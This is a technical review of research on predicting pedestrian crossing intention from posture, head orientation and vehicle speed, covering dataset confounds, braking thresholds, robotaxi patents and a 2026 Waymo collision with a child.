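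### What a predictor receives

Lorenzo, Parra and Sotelo (2021), in *IntFormer*, describe a typical setup. The network receives 16 video frames, about half a second. The clip ends one to two seconds before the pedestrian starts to cross or, if they don't cross, before they were last visible. Each frame supplies four inputs:

- the box around the pedestrian, as four numbers
- the keypoints, as 36 numbers if the pose network finds 18 points
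- a crop of the image showing the pedestrian, here 112 by 112 pixels
- the ego-vehicle's speed, as one number

A separate part of the network usually summarises each input over the whole clip. The network then joins the summaries, and its final layers turn them into a probability of crossing.

The inputs overlap. Keypoints are positions in the image, so the outermost ones nearly mark the edges of the bounding box and move with it when the pedestrian walks. The image crop also shows the posture that the keypoints describe. Removing the keypoints therefore doesn't remove all information about posture, and a network that receives only keypoints still has the pedestrian's position.

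### Removing an input or shuffling it

In an *ablation*, researchers train the network again without one of its inputs and compare the scores. *Permutation importance* requires no retraining. Researchers take the finished network, shuffle one input among the samples so that each pedestrian has, say, somebody else's keypoints, and measure how far the score drops:

PI = (1/N) × Σ (M_original − M_shuffled,j)

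M is a score such as accuracy, N is the number of shuffles, and the sum is over all N shuffles. If a network classifies 880 of 1,000 pedestrians correctly and an average of 867 after the keypoints are shuffled, the importance of the keypoints is 1.3 percentage points.

An ablation measures how much worse a network does when trained without an input, while permutation importance measures how much a trained network relies on an input by shuffling its values between examples. Suppose the box and the keypoints both show that a man is walking towards the road. A network trained without keypoints could learn this from the box and predict just as well. A trained network that uses both would make more mistakes if shuffling replaced his keypoints with those of a woman walking the other way. But if a network had learned to use only the box, shuffling the keypoints would not change its predictions,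 even if the keypoints could predict crossing well on their own.

### Five models on PIE

Azarmi, Rezaei and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Importance in Pedestrian Intention Prediction*, calculated permutation importance for five published models with different designs. All five use boxes, keypoints, vehicle speed and a "local context" image of the pedestrian and immediate surroundings. The test covered 892 PIE samples not used in training, including 258 crossings.

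| Shuffled input | Average loss of accuracy | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Box | 9.1 points | 1.2 |
| Vehicle speed | 5.1 points | 2.1 |
| Local image | 4.7 points | 0.7 |
| Keypoints | 1.3 points | 0.5 |

Keypoints were the least important input for all five models. Azarmi and colleagues note that this contradicts several studies that consider pose very important. They suggest that pose networks make too many errors on distant or partly hidden people, whereas the boxes and speeds in PIE are accurate. People drew or checked the boxes, and the car's sensors supplied the speed. A car in traffic would have to use boxes from a detector, so their advantage over keypoints would probably be smaller.

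The tests also put posture at a disadvantage because the models predicted the pedestrian's actions only half a second ahead. In the Braunschweig experiment, head turning was a better predictor than movement only early in the approach, and movement should predict best by the time the action is half a second away.

Azarmi and colleagues also shuffled inputs within groups of similar scenes, so that a pedestrian at a red light, for example, received keypoints only from others at red lights. Pose mattered more when the light was red for the car than when it was green. It also mattered more when the car had stopped, where its importance was 1.8 points for the model PCPA and 3.4 for VMIGI, a graph-based model. They suggest that a stationary camera records posture more clearly. Another possible reason is that a stopped car's speed is always zero, so the models must rely on their other inputs.

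### The human driver's braking

Vehicle speed predicts crossing in the PIE dataset surprisingly well, even without any information about the pedestrian. Azarmi and colleagues trained a model on speed alone and got an AUROC of 0.83. Lorenzo and colleagues did the same and got an AUROC of 0.82 and an accuracy of 86%, compared with 72% for always predicting "won't cross".

Most crossings in PIE happened when the car was stationary or moving slowly, often because its human driver had already slowed down for somebody about to cross. A model trained on PIE can therefore learn to recognise the driver's reaction instead of the pedestrian's behaviour.

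To test for this, Azarmi and colleagues swapped car speeds between different kinds of scenes. The AUROC fell by 12.8 points when they gave constant speeds to scenes in which pedestrians crossed and the car slowed. It fell by 7.8 points when they gave decreasing speeds to scenes in which nobody crossed and the car's speed was constant.

This correlation could mislead an automated car. Suppose the car at first fails to detect the woman at the kerb and keeps its speed. A predictor trained on PIE would then treat the steady speed as evidence that she won't cross, which would make the car less likely to slow down.

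The car's speed is still a partly legitimate input because pedestrians respond to it, as those in the Leeds experiments did when the car braked. But recordings of human drivers can't be used to separate this effect from drivers slowing down for pedestrians, because both make slow cars and crossings occur together.

Azarmi and colleagues replaced speed with the rate at which the distance between the car and the pedestrian changed. Exchanging this rate between scenes reduced the AUROC by 6.9 and 4.8 points, less than exchanging speed did, but the models didn't become more accurate. The new input also still reveals the driver's braking, because the distance to a pedestrian standing ahead of the car shrinks at almost exactly the car's speed.

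The confound may also make posture look less useful than it is. A driver who sees a pedestrian glance over her shoulder and turn towards the road may slow down. The recorded speed then reflects the driver's reaction to the pedestrian's posture, so her keypoints add less to a model that already uses that speed.

### Rare and dangerous crossings

If models rely on the driver's braking, they should do worst when somebody crosses and the car isn't slowing down. Azarmi and colleagues picked out several dangerous situations of this kind. Every pedestrian in them crossed, so a model's accuracy is the share of crossings that it predicted:

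| Situation | Crossings | Predicted by worst model | Predicted by best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The car is accelerating | 17 | 2 | 7 |
| Away from an intersection, within 15 m of the car | 6 | 1 | 3 |
| The car's light is green | 28 | 6 | 13 |
| Away from an intersection, no zebra crossing, constant speed | 8 | 2 | 3 |

In the green-light cases, the car was turning into the road the pedestrian was crossing. Azarmi and colleagues suggest adding the car's heading as an input.

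No model predicted more than half of the crossings in any row. VMIGI has a published accuracy of 92% on PIE, but it predicted only 5 of the 17 crossings in front of an accelerating car. The samples are too small to rank the models. The best result with an accelerating car was 7 of 17, which has a 95% confidence interval of about 22% to 64%. The figures are for complete models, so they don't show whether posture helped in these cases.

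The 17 crossings in front of an accelerating car make up only 1.9% of the 892 samples, so they barely affect overall accuracy. If better use of posture had let the best model predict all 17 correctly instead of 7, its overall accuracy would have risen by only 1.1 points. A small gain in overall accuracy could therefore hide a large improvement in dangerous cases.

### Conflicting ablations

Lorenzo and colleagues trained their network on all 15 combinations of the four inputs. With keypoints alone, its AUROC was 0.500, no better than chance, because it predicted that nobody would cross. They suggest that missing and misplaced keypoints caused this.

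A failure in training is a more likely explanation. The AUROC was 0.571 with boxes alone, but again exactly 0.500 with boxes and keypoints. The combined input contains everything in the boxes, so a properly trained network should have done at least as well. Lorenzo and colleagues used the same training settings for every combination, and those settings may not have suited the keypoints. Across the seven pairs of networks that differed only in whether they received keypoints, adding keypoints raised the AUROC four times and lowered it three times, and the average change was almost zero.

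Wang and Lai (2024), in *Multi-Modal Pedestrian Crossing Intention Prediction with Transformer-Based Model*, give another reason to doubt the IntFormer result. They also used a transformer and followed the same benchmark, but their AUROC on PIE from bounding boxes alone was 0.85, compared with IntFormer's 0.571. How researchers prepare the data and train the network can evidently matter far more than whether they include posture.

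Wang and Lai's full model converts 2D keypoints to 3D and estimates 3D head orientation from the image. Adding head orientation to boxes, speed and traffic information left the AUROC on PIE at 0.89 and lowered accuracy from 0.92 to 0.91. On JAADbeh, it raised the AUROC from 0.57 to 0.62. But boxes alone had also scored 0.62, so head orientation only recovered what the model had lost when speed was added. The model received the 3D keypoints together with two kinds of image, so the improvement in that step can't be credited to posture.

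Yang and colleagues' FHPE-Net seems to contradict this, since removing its head angles lowered its accuracy on PIE by 8 points, to 0.82. But Wang and Lai got 0.87 from bounding boxes alone, so some of the gain from head angles may come from a weak baseline.

In *Spatiotemporal Relationship Reasoning for Pedestrian Intent Prediction*, Liu, Adeli and colleagues (2020) found that adding keypoints lowered their network's accuracy on JAAD from 79.3% to 76.1%. Their network links an image of the pedestrian to nearby vehicles, crosswalks and traffic lights, and predicts crossing up to one second ahead. They think poor keypoints acted as noise. The keypoints may also have had little to add because the network already had the pedestrian's image.

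They also tested an earlier keypoint-only method, which reached 67%. It uses the neck, shoulders, hips, knees and ankles but no point on the face, so its result is weak evidence about head direction. The original version of that method had left out pedestrians less than 60 pixels wide, whose keypoints are the hardest to locate.

The best result for keypoints alone is recent. Li and Wang (2026), in *STC-MGNet*, use a network that treats the body as a graph, with joints as points and the connections between them as lines. Its clips last about a second, twice the usual length. On PIE it had an AUROC of 0.89 with keypoints alone, which is a long way from IntFormer's 0.500:

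| Input | Accuracy | AUROC | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keypoints | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.47 |
| Keypoints and image | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.48 |
| Keypoints and speed | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.57 |
| All three | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.77 |

Li and Wang conclude that the image and speed add complementary information, and recall rose from 47% to 77% when they were added. But the AUROC hardly changed, so the network with keypoints alone ranked pedestrians by how likely they were to cross about as well. Its threshold may have been too strict, in which case a lower one would have given a similar balance of precision and recall.

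Li and Wang's keypoint network had an AUROC of 0.89, but this may partly reflect the pedestrian's position and movement, which keypoints capture along with posture. Li and Wang didn't test the network with bounding boxes instead of keypoints, a comparison that could have shown how much posture contributed. On JAADbeh, keypoints alone had an AUROC of only 0.59.

Results from two other recent models don't establish how much the cues add. The model in *Adaptive Cross-Modal Fusion with Sparse Attention for Pedestrian Crossing Intention Prediction* (Rahman, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses keypoints and reached an accuracy of 0.92 on PIE, but every version in the ablation kept the keypoints. *ACIT* (Li and Müller, 2025) used no keypoints or head angles and still reached 0.70 on JAADbeh, the same as STC-MGNet, but it receives an image of the pedestrian and may pick up posture from that.

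### Accurate labels and the effect of speed

*Multi-Context Fusion Transformer for Pedestrian Crossing Intention Prediction in Urban Environments* avoids the problem of poor keypoints by giving its model, MFT, the datasets' hand-made behaviour labels. The labels record whether the pedestrian is walking, looking at the car or gesturing, and in which direction they are moving. For JAAD, they also record nodding. The ablation measures how much these labels add, both with and without the car's motion as an input. All versions also received the pedestrian's bounding box and information about the street. The table gives accuracy, then AUROC.

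| Dataset and car's motion | Without behaviour labels | With behaviour labels |
|---|---|---|
| PIE, motion left out | 0.77 / 0.70 | 0.83 / 0.80 |
| PIE, motion included | 0.88 / 0.93 | 0.90 / 0.89 |
| JAADbeh, motion left out | 0.61 / 0.49 | 0.70 / 0.67 |
| JAADbeh, motion included | 0.68 / 0.69 | 0.74 / 0.70 |

On both datasets, the behaviour labels added more when the model had no information about the car's motion. On PIE, they raised accuracy by 6 points when the model wasn't given the car's speed and by 2 points when it was. This would be expected if the car's speed already reflected some of the pedestrian's behaviour.

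The labels appeared to lower the AUROC on PIE, but this may be chance, since the full model's AUROC had a standard deviation of 0.03 over five training runs. A bigger limitation is that the ablation removed all the behaviour labels together, so most of the gain could come from the labels for walking and direction of movement, and little or none from the label for looking.

Body orientation has had the least testing as a separate input. BA-PTP, the model in *On-Board Pedestrian Trajectory Prediction Using Behavioral Features* (2022), predicts a pedestrian's future path rather than whether they will cross. It did best with body orientation and keypoints added to bounding boxes and the car's own movement. Adding head orientation made it slightly worse. That makes sense for predicting a path, because people tend to walk where their torso faces, even when they turn their heads to look elsewhere.

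These figures are the changes in prediction performance when a model received each cue in addition to its other inputs. For Azarmi and colleagues, they are the drop in performance when the cue was shuffled.

| Source | Cue | Dataset | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Azarmi and colleagues | Keypoints | PIE | +1.3 points | +1.4 points |
| Lorenzo and colleagues | Keypoints | PIE | −2.6 | −0.5 |
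| Liu and colleagues | Keypoints | JAAD | −3.2 | Not given |
| Wang and Lai | Head orientation | PIE | −1 | 0 |
| Wang and Lai | Head orientation | JAADbeh | +1 | +5 |
| Yang and colleagues | Head angles | PIE | +8 | Not given |
| MFT | Behaviour labels | PIE | +2 | −4 |
| MFT | Behaviour labels | JAADbeh | +6 | +1 |

### What a small effect can mean

The gains may well be small because posture in a half-second clip is a weak predictor of crossing. The sequence of looks that distinguished the two groups in Braunschweig takes longer than that. A model given only a fragment of the sequence can't distinguish a pedestrian who is finding the car from one who is checking the other lane. Low importance in such a model therefore doesn't show that the whole sequence is uninformative.

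The cue could also be informative but badly measured. Pose networks misplace hidden and distant joints, and the predictor receives those errors as apparent movement. Even accurate keypoints are hard to learn from. A clip of 16 frames contains 576 keypoint coordinates but only 16 vehicle speeds, and PIE has just 880 pedestrians for training. A network can learn to associate a slow car with crossing from far fewer examples than it needs to recognize a head turn from coordinates.

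Overlap with other inputs probably explains much of the keypoints' low importance in Azarmi and colleagues' study. When the keypoints were shuffled, the models still had the bounding box, which shows movement, and an image of the pedestrian, which shows posture. The models also had the car's speed, chosen by a driver who could see the pedestrian. A developer who has all these inputs loses little by leaving out the keypoints. But that wouldn't justify ignoring posture in an automated car, which has no human driver's reaction to use instead.

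Average scores may also hide cases where posture helps. MFT's accuracy on PIE fell from 0.90 when predicting one to two seconds ahead to 0.85 at two to three seconds, which leaves more room for an early cue to help. But the ablation of behaviour labels covers only predictions one to two seconds ahead, and PIE has too few dangerous cases to reveal such a benefit.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

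Researchers could distinguish these explanations by training the same network without body or head angles, with angles estimated from the video, and with accurate angles from motion sensors worn by the pedestrians. They would train each version with and without bounding boxes and vehicle speed, and report results separately for one, two, three and four seconds before the crossing. The clips would have to be several seconds long. Using angles instead of raw keypoints would keep the pedestrian's position out of the posture input. Researchers would also have to leave out the image crop, because it shows posture too.

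| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Accurate angles don't help, even early and without the other inputs | Posture is a weak cue |
| Accurate angles help, but estimated angles don't | Measurement is too poor |
| Angles help only without boxes or speed | The other inputs already carry the information |
| Angles help only early or in rare cases | Average scores hide the benefit |

Some of these results could occur together. Repeating each training run several times would show whether a difference of a point or two exceeds the normal variation between runs.

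The car's speed would have to follow a fixed programme so that it couldn't reveal a driver's reaction to the pedestrian. This is easy to arrange in a virtual street, but it would be dangerous on a real one because the car would sometimes have to keep its speed while somebody stepped into the road.

Comparing models on rare cases, such as dangerous crossings, would require far more data. Researchers would need roughly 400 dangerous crossings per model to reliably distinguish a model that predicts 50% of them from one that predicts 40%, or fewer if they tested both models on the same people. Azarmi and colleagues had only 258 crossings of any kind.

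## What a vehicle can safely do with these cues

A vehicle needs a rule for turning a crossing probability into a decision about speed, and that rule depends on the consequences of its mistakes. Failing to brake for a pedestrian who steps out can kill them, while braking for one who stays on the kerb delays the passengers and may surprise the driver behind.

### The braking threshold

Let p be the probability that a pedestrian will cross in front of the car, F the cost of braking for nothing, and M the cost of failing to brake for someone who crosses. Braking has an expected cost of (1 − p)·F and carrying on has an expected cost of p·M, so braking is cheaper when

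p > F / (F + M)

If M is 1,000 times F, the threshold is 1/1,001, or about 0.1%.

Suppose the woman at the kerb has a 10% chance of stepping out, and looking at the car lowers it to 5%. Both figures are far above the 0.1% threshold, so the car should brake either way. Her look would have to cut the odds of a crossing by a factor of about 111 to bring her below the threshold. In the JAAD count, looking or not looking shifted the odds by a factor of less than three, which is too little to change the decision.

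The factor of 1,000 is only an illustration, but the conclusion holds for a wide range of values. Her look would change the decision only if failing to brake were between 9 and 19 times as bad as braking unnecessarily, and running someone over is far worse than that.

With a threshold of 0.1%, a cue that halves the probability of crossing matters only for people whose initial probability is between 0.1% and 0.2%. Probabilities that small are hard to check. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one in 1,000 pedestrians of some kind will cross, researchers would need to observe about 3,000 of them and see none cross. The PIE dataset has 1,842 pedestrians of all kinds.

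### A field test on a campus

Morales Alvarez, Moreno and colleagues (2020), in *Autonomous Driving*, tested a crossing predictor on recordings from a real automated car. For two days, the car drove across a university campus to an intersection that pedestrians often use, with a person in the back seat who could stop it in an emergency. In some runs it displayed a pair of open or closed eyes, or a green or red light, to tell people whether it had detected them or whether they could cross. The predictor, a network trained on PIE, used each person's keypoints, position and surroundings, along with the car's speed. The researchers ran it on the video afterwards, so it never controlled the car.

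The network predicted correctly for 75% of the 392 pedestrians. It predicted "won't cross" for 51 of the 218 who crossed and "will cross" for 47 of the 174 who didn't. If one missed crossing is as bad as 1,000 needless stops, these errors are as bad as 51,047 needless stops, whereas braking for every pedestrian would have caused 174.

That comparison understates how many crossings the network could predict, since it would have missed fewer with a lower threshold. A missed prediction also need not cause a collision, because the car can still brake when it detects the person stepping out. The low speed probably did more for safety than the predictor could have, as the test car never exceeded 20 km/h and needs about 2 m to stop from that speed, excluding reaction time.

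Morales Alvarez and colleagues left out pedestrians more than 15 m away because keypoints were unreliable at that distance. A car at 50 km/h covers 15 m in about a second, so a predictor with that range would be little use on an ordinary city street. Some of the errors came from slight turns of the car, which made pedestrians appear to move, and others came from crowds and low sun, which spoiled the keypoints.

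### Easing off early

The cues are more useful when the response causes little disruption and the car still has time to correct a mistake. Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h, and a woman walking along the pavement 60 m ahead turns her torso towards the road. Through a long lens with a focal length of 3,000 pixels, she appears as large as she would at 20 m in the earlier examples, so the car can detect the turn.

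If the car slows gently at 1 m/s² for two seconds, its speed drops to 43 km/h. If she then steps out, it can stop in the remaining 34 m by braking at about 2 m/s². If it had not slowed, it would have to brake at 3 m/s², which is less comfortable but still easily possible. If she stays on the pavement, the car speeds up again and has lost about 0.3 seconds.

Here, a car that ignores the cue has to stop more firmly but still avoids a collision. If a firmer stop is ten times as bad as slowing unnecessarily, the car should ease off when the probability that she will cross exceeds 1/11, or about 9%. A turn of her torso that raises this probability from 5% to 15% would then change what the car should do. The probabilities are invented, but the timing fits the evidence because the car is more than four seconds away, when posture may provide information that her walking speed does not.

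### Adding caution but not removing it

A cautious designer could apply an asymmetric rule: signs of inattention may make the car more careful, but signs of attention may not make it less careful. One way to implement this is to estimate the crossing probability with and without the attention cues and use the higher figure:

p_used = max(p_without, p_with)

Under this rule, the cues can raise the car's estimate of the probability that a pedestrian will cross, but they cannot lower it. Suppose the estimate without the cues is 4%. If the pedestrian is reading her phone and the estimate rises to 8%, the car uses 8%. If she looks at the car and the estimate falls to 2%, the car still uses 4%. The rule compares probabilities instead of labels because some predictors treat "not looking", or a face hidden by an umbrella, as evidence against a crossing.

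The main argument for the asymmetric rule is that before a car can be less cautious, it has to infer gaze from head orientation, awareness from gaze, and a decision to wait from awareness, and each of these inferences is doubtful. On a street where few people are looking, most of those the detector marks as looking could be people who hadn't looked. Under the rule, these mistakes have no effect because the car doesn't become less cautious when it detects looking, while mistaking a wallet for a phone delays the car slightly.

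Even a correct inference about awareness can mislead. A pedestrian may see the car and step out because she expects it to stop.

### Crowds

The rule can make the car too cautious, because the car always acts on the more worrying of two uncertain estimates. Suppose a detector wrongly marks one attentive person in five as inattentive. With 20 attentive people at the kerb and independent errors, it would mark at least one as inattentive 99% of the time. A human driver might edge forward after seeing that everyone has noticed the car, but a car that never counts attention as a reason to proceed could be stuck.

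Pedestrians may also learn to exploit a robotaxi that always yields. Changing Lanes' *Robotaxis Have a Bullying Problem* argues that such a vehicle removes the risk that now discourages people from walking out in front of traffic.

Waymo has already moved towards less hesitant driving. In The Wall Street Journal's *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025), Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management at Waymo, says the company has been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive". A pedestrian told the newspaper that a Waymo started accelerating as soon as he had walked past its front.

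That manoeuvre may have startled him, but the car needs to judge only his position and movement, not his attention. A car in a crowd can use the same evidence. At 5 km/h it can stop within about half a metre, including a reaction time of 0.3 seconds, so it can creep forward and check whether people stop or step back. Driving slowly also makes a mistake less harmful. If a missed crossing were as bad as 20 needless stops instead of 1,000, the probability of crossing at which the car should brake would rise from 0.1% to about 5%.

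Creeping forward won't always work, because a steady stream of people can keep walking. It can also intimidate someone who hasn't noticed the car. The objection is therefore a good reason to relax the rule at walking pace, where a wrong guess about a pedestrian's attention does the least harm, but not at 50 km/h.

### What developers describe

In its 2022 explanation of how its cars use keypoints, *Utilizing key point and pose estimation for the task of autonomous driving*, Waymo says that head direction often indicates where people plan to go, and body orientation shows where they are already heading. The first claim fits someone walking along the pavement who looks across the road before turning. It fits people about to cross from a kerb less well, because they look left and right for traffic rather than straight ahead at their destination.

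Waymo also describes pedestrians in San Francisco who wait at the very edge of a crosswalk. They may look about to walk in front of the car but end up crossing behind it. The company says its car is prepared for either. That is compatible with the asymmetric rule, since the car uses posture to predict what the pedestrian will do but doesn't rely on that prediction being right.

A Waymo patent application, *Gaze and Awareness Prediction Using a Neural Network Model* (2023), describes a network that estimates a person's gaze from a camera image of the upper body and from lidar points. During training, the network also learns to predict the torso's direction, so that it doesn't mistake that for gaze. In one version, a person counts as aware of anything within a 120-degree span centred on their gaze. Twenty metres ahead, that span reaches 35 m to each side. The person can also count as aware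 of something they looked at earlier.

The patent application suggests leaving more room around somebody who is probably unaware of the car. If a pedestrian at a crosswalk is looking down at a phone, the system may predict that they will cross, and the car slows or yields. Both responses add caution. But the application also proposes using awareness to judge whether it is safe to drive close to somebody, which could make the car less cautious based on a very loose definition of looking. The application describes a possible design and doesn't establish what the cars do.

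Another patent application, *Pedestrian Crossing Intent Yielding* (2023), gives each pedestrian one score for wanting to cross and another for actually crossing, and the two scores can have different thresholds. If somebody wants to cross but will probably wait, the car may continue or may yield as a courtesy. A related Waymo patent, *Pedestrian intent yielding* (Mneimneh, Dorsey and Yan, 2024), converts the intention prediction into a score for whether the car should yield.

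Predictions of crossing intent can conflict with traffic law. Ionescu (2024), in *Waymo Robotaxis Often Fail to Stop for Pedestrians*, summarises a Washington Post column by Geoffrey Fowler, who tested Waymo's cars at a marked crosswalk in San Francisco. In more than 20 attempts, the cars stopped for him about three times in ten, according to results quoted in Slashdot's *Should Waymo Robotaxis Always Stop For Pedestrians In Crosswalks?* Waymo told him that its cars consider "signals of pedestrian intent", including forward motion. Fowler replied that California law requires cars to stop for anyone in a crosswalk, and Philip Koopman, an automated-vehicle safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, agreed that they should have stopped.

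Fowler's test also shows a weakness in judging such predictions by their accuracy. He waited whenever a car kept going, so a prediction that he would wait came true partly because of the car's own behaviour. The outcome therefore can't show whether the car should have yielded.

Amazon Science's *How the Zoox robotaxi predicts everything everywhere all at once* describes an input that directly concerns pedestrians' attention. The predictor used by Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, might receive a 1 for a pedestrian holding a phone and a 0 for one without. It forecasts movements up to about eight seconds ahead and updates the forecasts ten times a second. A network trained on this input could learn to raise or lower its crossing estimate for phone users, so the input alone doesn't guarantee more caution.

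### Setting uncertain cases aside

A car could also use a prediction only when it is likely to be reliable. Ashayer and colleagues tested this approach, called *selective prediction*, on two versions of PSI, a set of driving videos in which annotators judged and explained pedestrians' intentions. They measured how unusual each case was by its *Mahalanobis distance* from the training examples:

D² = (x − m)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − m)

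x is the list of numbers that represents the case inside the network, m is the average over the training examples, and Σ describes how those numbers normally vary together. If the list has only one number, D is how many standard deviations the case lies from the average. The most successful version measured the distance separately for crossing and non-crossing examples.

Leaving out the most unusual cases raised the accuracy on the rest:

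| Cases kept | PSI 1.0 | PSI 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 88.8% | 70.8% |
| 90% | 91.4% | 73.1% |
| 80% | 93.5% | 75.2% |

The paper's abstract gives a gain of up to 0.4 percentage points at 80% coverage, but its detailed results show gains of 4.7 and 4.4 points, so the abstract's figure is probably a mistake.

The network makes 292 mistakes for every 1,000 pedestrians in PSI 2.0. Setting aside 200 of these pedestrians removes about 94 mistakes, so the method finds cases where the network is barely better than chance. But about 198 mistakes remain among the 800 pedestrians for whom the car would rely on the network's predictions.

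In one example, parked cars hid a pedestrian's lower body. The network lowered its estimate of the crossing probability to 23%, yet the distance was almost the same as for a clearly visible pedestrian on a crosswalk. Selective prediction would not have set this case aside. A car that brakes when the crossing probability exceeds 0.1% would still have slowed down.

A moving car must always choose a speed, so it needs a fallback when its predictions are uncertain. It could ignore the attention cues and slow down, or request help from a person. Requesting help works badly when many cars need it at once. Stanford CIS, a research centre on internet law and policy, quotes a Waymo statement that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals in a day during a power cut in December 2025, but a spike in requests for confirmation created a backlog that added to the congestion. A crowd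 at night could likewise make many predictions uncertain at once.

### A child hidden by stopped cars

On January 23, 2026, a driverless Waymo hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. She had got out of a car in a queue and run into the road between that car and a large SUV in front of it. The Waymo was travelling at 17 mph in the opposite direction to the queue. The girl reported minor injuries. These preliminary findings are from the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). The board had not determined the probable cause when it released them in March.

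Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) states that the car detected the child as soon as she began to emerge and braked to under 6 mph before hitting her. According to the company's model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. That comparison covers only the reaction after she appeared, and a human driver might have approached more slowly after seeing the school and the queue.

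US regulators are examining that earlier choice. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's *ODI Resume* (2026) opened an investigation into whether the car showed appropriate caution given the school, the time of day and the children nearby. Koopman, in *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, points out that companies stress how suddenly such conflicts arise. KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* reports that, according to federal records, this was the second time a Waymo had made contact with a child.

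Head and body cues could hardly have helped while the SUV hid her, but a slightly lower speed might have. Constant braking over a given distance reduces the square of the speed by a fixed amount. Slowing from 17 to 6 mph reduces it by 17² − 6², or 253, which is more than the 15², or 225, needed to stop a car going 15 mph. With the same braking over the same distance, a car at that speed would have stopped before reaching her. This is a rough estimate from rounded speeds. The speed limit at that spot was 25 mph, but a 15 mph school zone had ended about 40 feet earlier.
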